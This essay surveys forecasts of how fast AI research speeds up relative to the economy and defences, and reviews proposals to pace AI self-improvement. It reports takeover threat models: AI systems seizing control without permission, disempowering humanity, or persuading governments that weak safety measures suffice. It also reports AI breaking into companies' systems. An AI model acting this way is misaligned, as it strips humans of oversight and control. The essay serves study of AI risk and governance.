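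If epistemics come first, people who use the right tools will understand their situation better than anyone can today. Forethought would then prepare for ambitious coordination and put less effort into plans that rely on how committees and agencies work now. The main danger is that AI assistants could mislead many people at once, so someone also has to work out how to tell which ones to trust.

Forethought addresses the objection that people should prepare only for AGI because it matters most. It replies that this is an implicit bet on the silent path, and considers two reasons for making that bet.

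One objection is that AGI might arrive too quickly for anything else to change first. Forethought doubts this because existing systems already seem close to ones that could have large effects, and technologies rarely improve in huge jumps. Adoption can also be sudden once a product is good enough, as it was with smartphones and automated translation. Some tools don't need many users to have wide influence. If journalists relied on an automated forecaster, it could influence everyone who read their articles.

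The other reason is that work on the silent path might matter more, since few other people would be paying attention to it. Forethought thinks the other paths offer opportunities too, and often finds the specific proposals for the silent path underwhelming, though it calls this a subjective judgement. It adds that only people alive before the first big change can influence that change, while later problems may get huge amounts of AI labour. But some later problems need an early start, such as replacing encryption, which is slow.

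The events of 2026 strengthen the first reason and weaken the second. AI research has sped up at Anthropic while employment and productivity have barely moved, which looks more like the silent path than a turbocharged economy. But the speedup has not been silent, because AI companies' own employees and leaders are publicly asking for ways to slow it down. Anyone preparing for this path is therefore now one of many.

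### Closing a gap

Forethought also suggests that people may be able to change the order. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and would try to avoid it by speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as tools for coordination.

Changing the order might achieve more than slowing everything down. Suppose a danger will arrive in three years and the defence against it in four, leaving the world exposed for a year. If work on both went at half the speed, the danger would arrive in six years and the defence in eight, so the exposure would last two years. At twice the speed, it would last six months. No change of pace that affects both equally would get the defence there first, but developing the defence a year sooner or delaying the danger by a year would remove the gap.

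This argument assumes that every step of the work speeds up and slows down together. In practice, AI speeds up research much more than delivery. Suppose instead that the danger takes three years of research to develop, while the defence takes two years of research and then 18 months of manufacturing and installation, which take the same time however fast the research goes.

| Speed of research | Danger arrives after | Defence is in place after | Defence compared with danger |
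|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | A year late |
| Unchanged | 3 years | 3.5 years | Six months late |
| Half as fast | 6 years | 5.5 years | Six months early |

Here, slowing all research equally does reverse the order, so that the defence comes first, if research runs at less than two thirds of its original speed. This works only because the defence needs less research than the danger. If it needed more, a general slowdown would lengthen the gap, as in the first example.

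Pace and order are therefore hard to separate whenever a defence includes a step that AI doesn't speed up. In cryptography, that step is installation, since the replacement methods already exist.

### Why the pace still matters

Laws, elections and courts run on calendar time too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in an essay that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If AI progressed ten times as fast, each House would face 20 years of progress at today's pace before voters could replace it.

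Chan and colleagues worry about the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, which work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack early to prevent this. Even a perfect order of inventions wouldn't help much if they all arrived before a legislature could meet again.

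A fast enough software loop might also make the order of later steps almost irrelevant. Suppose that at today's pace, AI that can run a laboratory would come five years before AI that can run a factory. If progress were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to six months. A government that takes a year to respond would have to deal with both at once.

But this works only for steps that the software can shorten. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time. They also think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes generally superhuman, which would give people more time to respond. A fast software loop therefore makes the order of digital changes matter less, but the gap between digital and physical changes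 matter more, as with viruses and vaccines.

### How order changes a forecast

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shows how much an assumption about order can change a forecast. Davidson measures the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily automate 100 per cent. "Readily" means that firms would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it, so the measure describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

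Davidson guesses that reaching 100 per cent takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20 per cent. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

If people did all the work, effective compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year on average, so the roughly 10,000-fold increase required for takeoff would take eight years (3.2⁸ ≈ 10,000). A fuller model with more bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years, and letting AI help with research and production shortens it to five. The median falls to about four years when Davidson allows for uncertainty in the inputs, mainly because the required increase can't be very large if AGI is easy to build.

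Finally, Davidson gives some weight to the possibility that software and hardware research are easier to automate than the rest of the economy. This assumption about order cuts the median in his model from about four years to three, because AI is already speeding up its own development when the measured period begins. That reduction of about a quarter is substantial, but smaller than the effect of letting AI help at all.

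The same simulations give a longer takeoff if the clock measures AI research instead of the whole economy:

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The research clock starts earlier, so it runs for longer. It may have started already at Anthropic, where AI's share of research and development work had passed 20 per cent by August 2026. Adding the median of 4.3 years to that date gives the end of 2030. This is a loose comparison, because Anthropic's figure leaves out chip research and covers only one company, while Davidson's clock measures what AI could do across the field.

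The report's other assumptions now look too cautious. Its median date for AGI was 2043, and it assumed that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take an enormous amount of computing power. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson calculates what would happen if training took 100,000 times less computing power. The chance of a takeoff in under a year rises from about 25 to about 40 per cent, and in under three years from 50 to 70 per cent. These higher figures are probably the better guide, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2023.

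Davidson also separates what AI can do from what people let it do. He expected AI's abilities to go from 20 to 100 per cent in about three years, but thought people would take about ten years to use AI that was aligned with human goals for nearly all economic tasks. New technologies spread slowly, workers will resist being replaced, and most people will be wary of handing important decisions to a machine. He expected much shorter delays inside AI research, which is roughly what happened in 2026. If AI isn't aligned, its effects could arrive faster than its abilities develop, because AI systems that tried to take control would act without permission.

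### Could the danger come before the growth?

Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI could disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, considers this kind of order much more likely and uses it to argue against measuring takeoff by GDP.

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. World output speeds up only after companies have invented new products, tested them, built factories and changed how people work, while taking control may require far fewer steps. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still advise a political faction or persuade a government that its safety measures are good enough. The AI doesn't have to act on its own,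 since a group of people could bring about the point of no return by using a powerful enough AI tool.

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. Colonial conquest also took centuries, so we can infer little from it about an event that might take months.

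The argument is stronger as an objection to measuring takeoff by GDP than as a prediction. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might come first, or at the same time, and claims only that the two depend on different abilities and delays. He prefers to describe a takeoff by whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, how many different projects lead the field, how worried people are and how strange the world has become.

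In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, who measures takeoff by world output, still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI would shorten product development so much that companies could put each system to work in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced.

Events so far in 2026 support Kokotajlo's order. AI has found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and has broken into real companies' systems, while the best estimates put its effect on US output below 1 per cent, mostly from building data centres. These events show that dangerous abilities can arrive well before growth, though they don't amount to a point of no return.

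Christiano's forecasts have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Patel summarizes his view as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. At today's growth rate, a takeover that soon would come long before output completed a four-year doubling. Christiano may still think the order he predicted earlier is more likely than not, but he evidently no longer expects growth to be a reliable warning sign.

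### What current forecasts assume

Forecasters who disagree about dates often disagree first about the order in which processes speed up. In November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years at most, after which automated research would fit many years of progress into one.

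In a follow-up, Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he claims that a narrow ability, AI research, will produce general ones. He has in mind, for example, all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 happening in a single year.

One objection to Patel's order is that AI research can't get ahead of other fields if better models need better data from experts in those fields. Patel and a Princeton student tested part of this by comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, but most of the gain from data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This supports Patel's order for pretraining, but it is weaker evidence for skills such as running a business, which people rarely write down in full.

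A year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had used the companies' training methods as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Companies were paying for practice environments to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser. He argued that this made no sense if AI that learns like a person was close. He can hold the new view without denying that, because narrow training could fail to produce a human-like learner directly but still produce an AI researcher that invents one.

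Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects a different order. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the industrial revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more powerful engines. On this view, very capable AI is only one of many changes needed, and software can't get far ahead of the others.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a large software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of all work is 2040.

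| Forecast | What speeds up first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research | Full automation of AI research probably in 2027 |
| Patel | AI research, then every other field | Better than the best experts at everything by 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI research, before most other work | Months-long research projects by mid-2028 if recent trends continue; ten times today's pace about 18 months after full automation |
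| Erdil | Many sectors that depend on one another | Full automation around 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks across the whole economy | Growth of 2.5 per cent by 2075, or explosive growth around 2060 |

The dates in the table aren't all for the same thing, since Chan and colleagues forecast what AI systems will be able to do, while Jones and Tonetti forecast income. AI research could be fully automated by 2030 while the economy kept growing at an ordinary pace for years, if the remaining physical tasks were hard enough to replace. But because Jones and Tonetti's model treats AI research like any other research, their slow case is a forecast of what happens if AI research doesn't speed up everything else in the way Patel describes.

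Kokotajlo and Erdil give different dates, but both think that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Their predictions for 2027 can be tested soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the robots arrive without runaway acceleration in AI research, physical work will have kept closer to software than Patel's order implies.

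Some forecasters have shortened their timelines because of METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's calculation that the AI 2027 scenario didn't reach the same speed-up until March 2027, which puts actual progress slightly ahead of the scenario. This extrapolation relies heavily on one company, and Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

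### Slowing one process

Most current proposals to slow AI development would slow one process relative to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint work by governments and industry to control the pace, and coordination with China.

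*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve AI. After training a new leading model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

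The wait lengthens the generation time of the software loop without affecting most other processes. Anthropic's version covers only research that aims to make future models more capable, so from the first day its staff could use a new model for safety research or for repairing software. This kind of change could close the gap in the invented example where the defence came a year late.

It may be too small, though. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a takeoff model by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. A delay of 126 days would shorten the invented one-year gap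 to about eight months, and it would end years before the first federal deadline for replacing encryption.

Critics have reached similar conclusions with simpler arithmetic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once the loop takes off. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

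A longer wait before internal deployment would do more. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. It also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which is to let only models at least nine months old help with AI research. The wait might have to grow because some faults appear only during long tasks or when many agents work together, and testers need calendar time to find them. The company could keep training the model in the meantime. Forbidding that too might only store up improvements that would then arrive all at once.

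Any such rule must also define the work it slows. A better coding agent speeds up AI research even if its developers built it for customers. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

Instead of a fixed wait, Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their leading algorithms until security and alignment are ready. This addresses the order directly, because the defences have to come first however long they take. But somebody has to decide when they are ready, and a company that is losing money or falling behind has a strong reason to decide early. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, but warn that a government could abuse this power to slow every company except a favoured one.

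The main objection to all of these proposals is also about order, but the order in which countries advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposed Amodei's earlier ideas, arguing that testing would create long queues and handicap the US against China, according to Fortune (2026). In response, the article points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That is a fair answer to the worry about competition at home, but not to the worry about China, whose companies wouldn't be in the queue. Amodei himself rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

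*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would restart development and go as slowly as possible without losing.

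Such an agreement needs its own preparation, because neither country will slow down for long unless it can check that the other has done so. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify compliance in advance, along with procedures for pausing particular AI research in data centres. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building those tools wouldn't slow development yet, but they may come too late to use if AI research is fully automated first.
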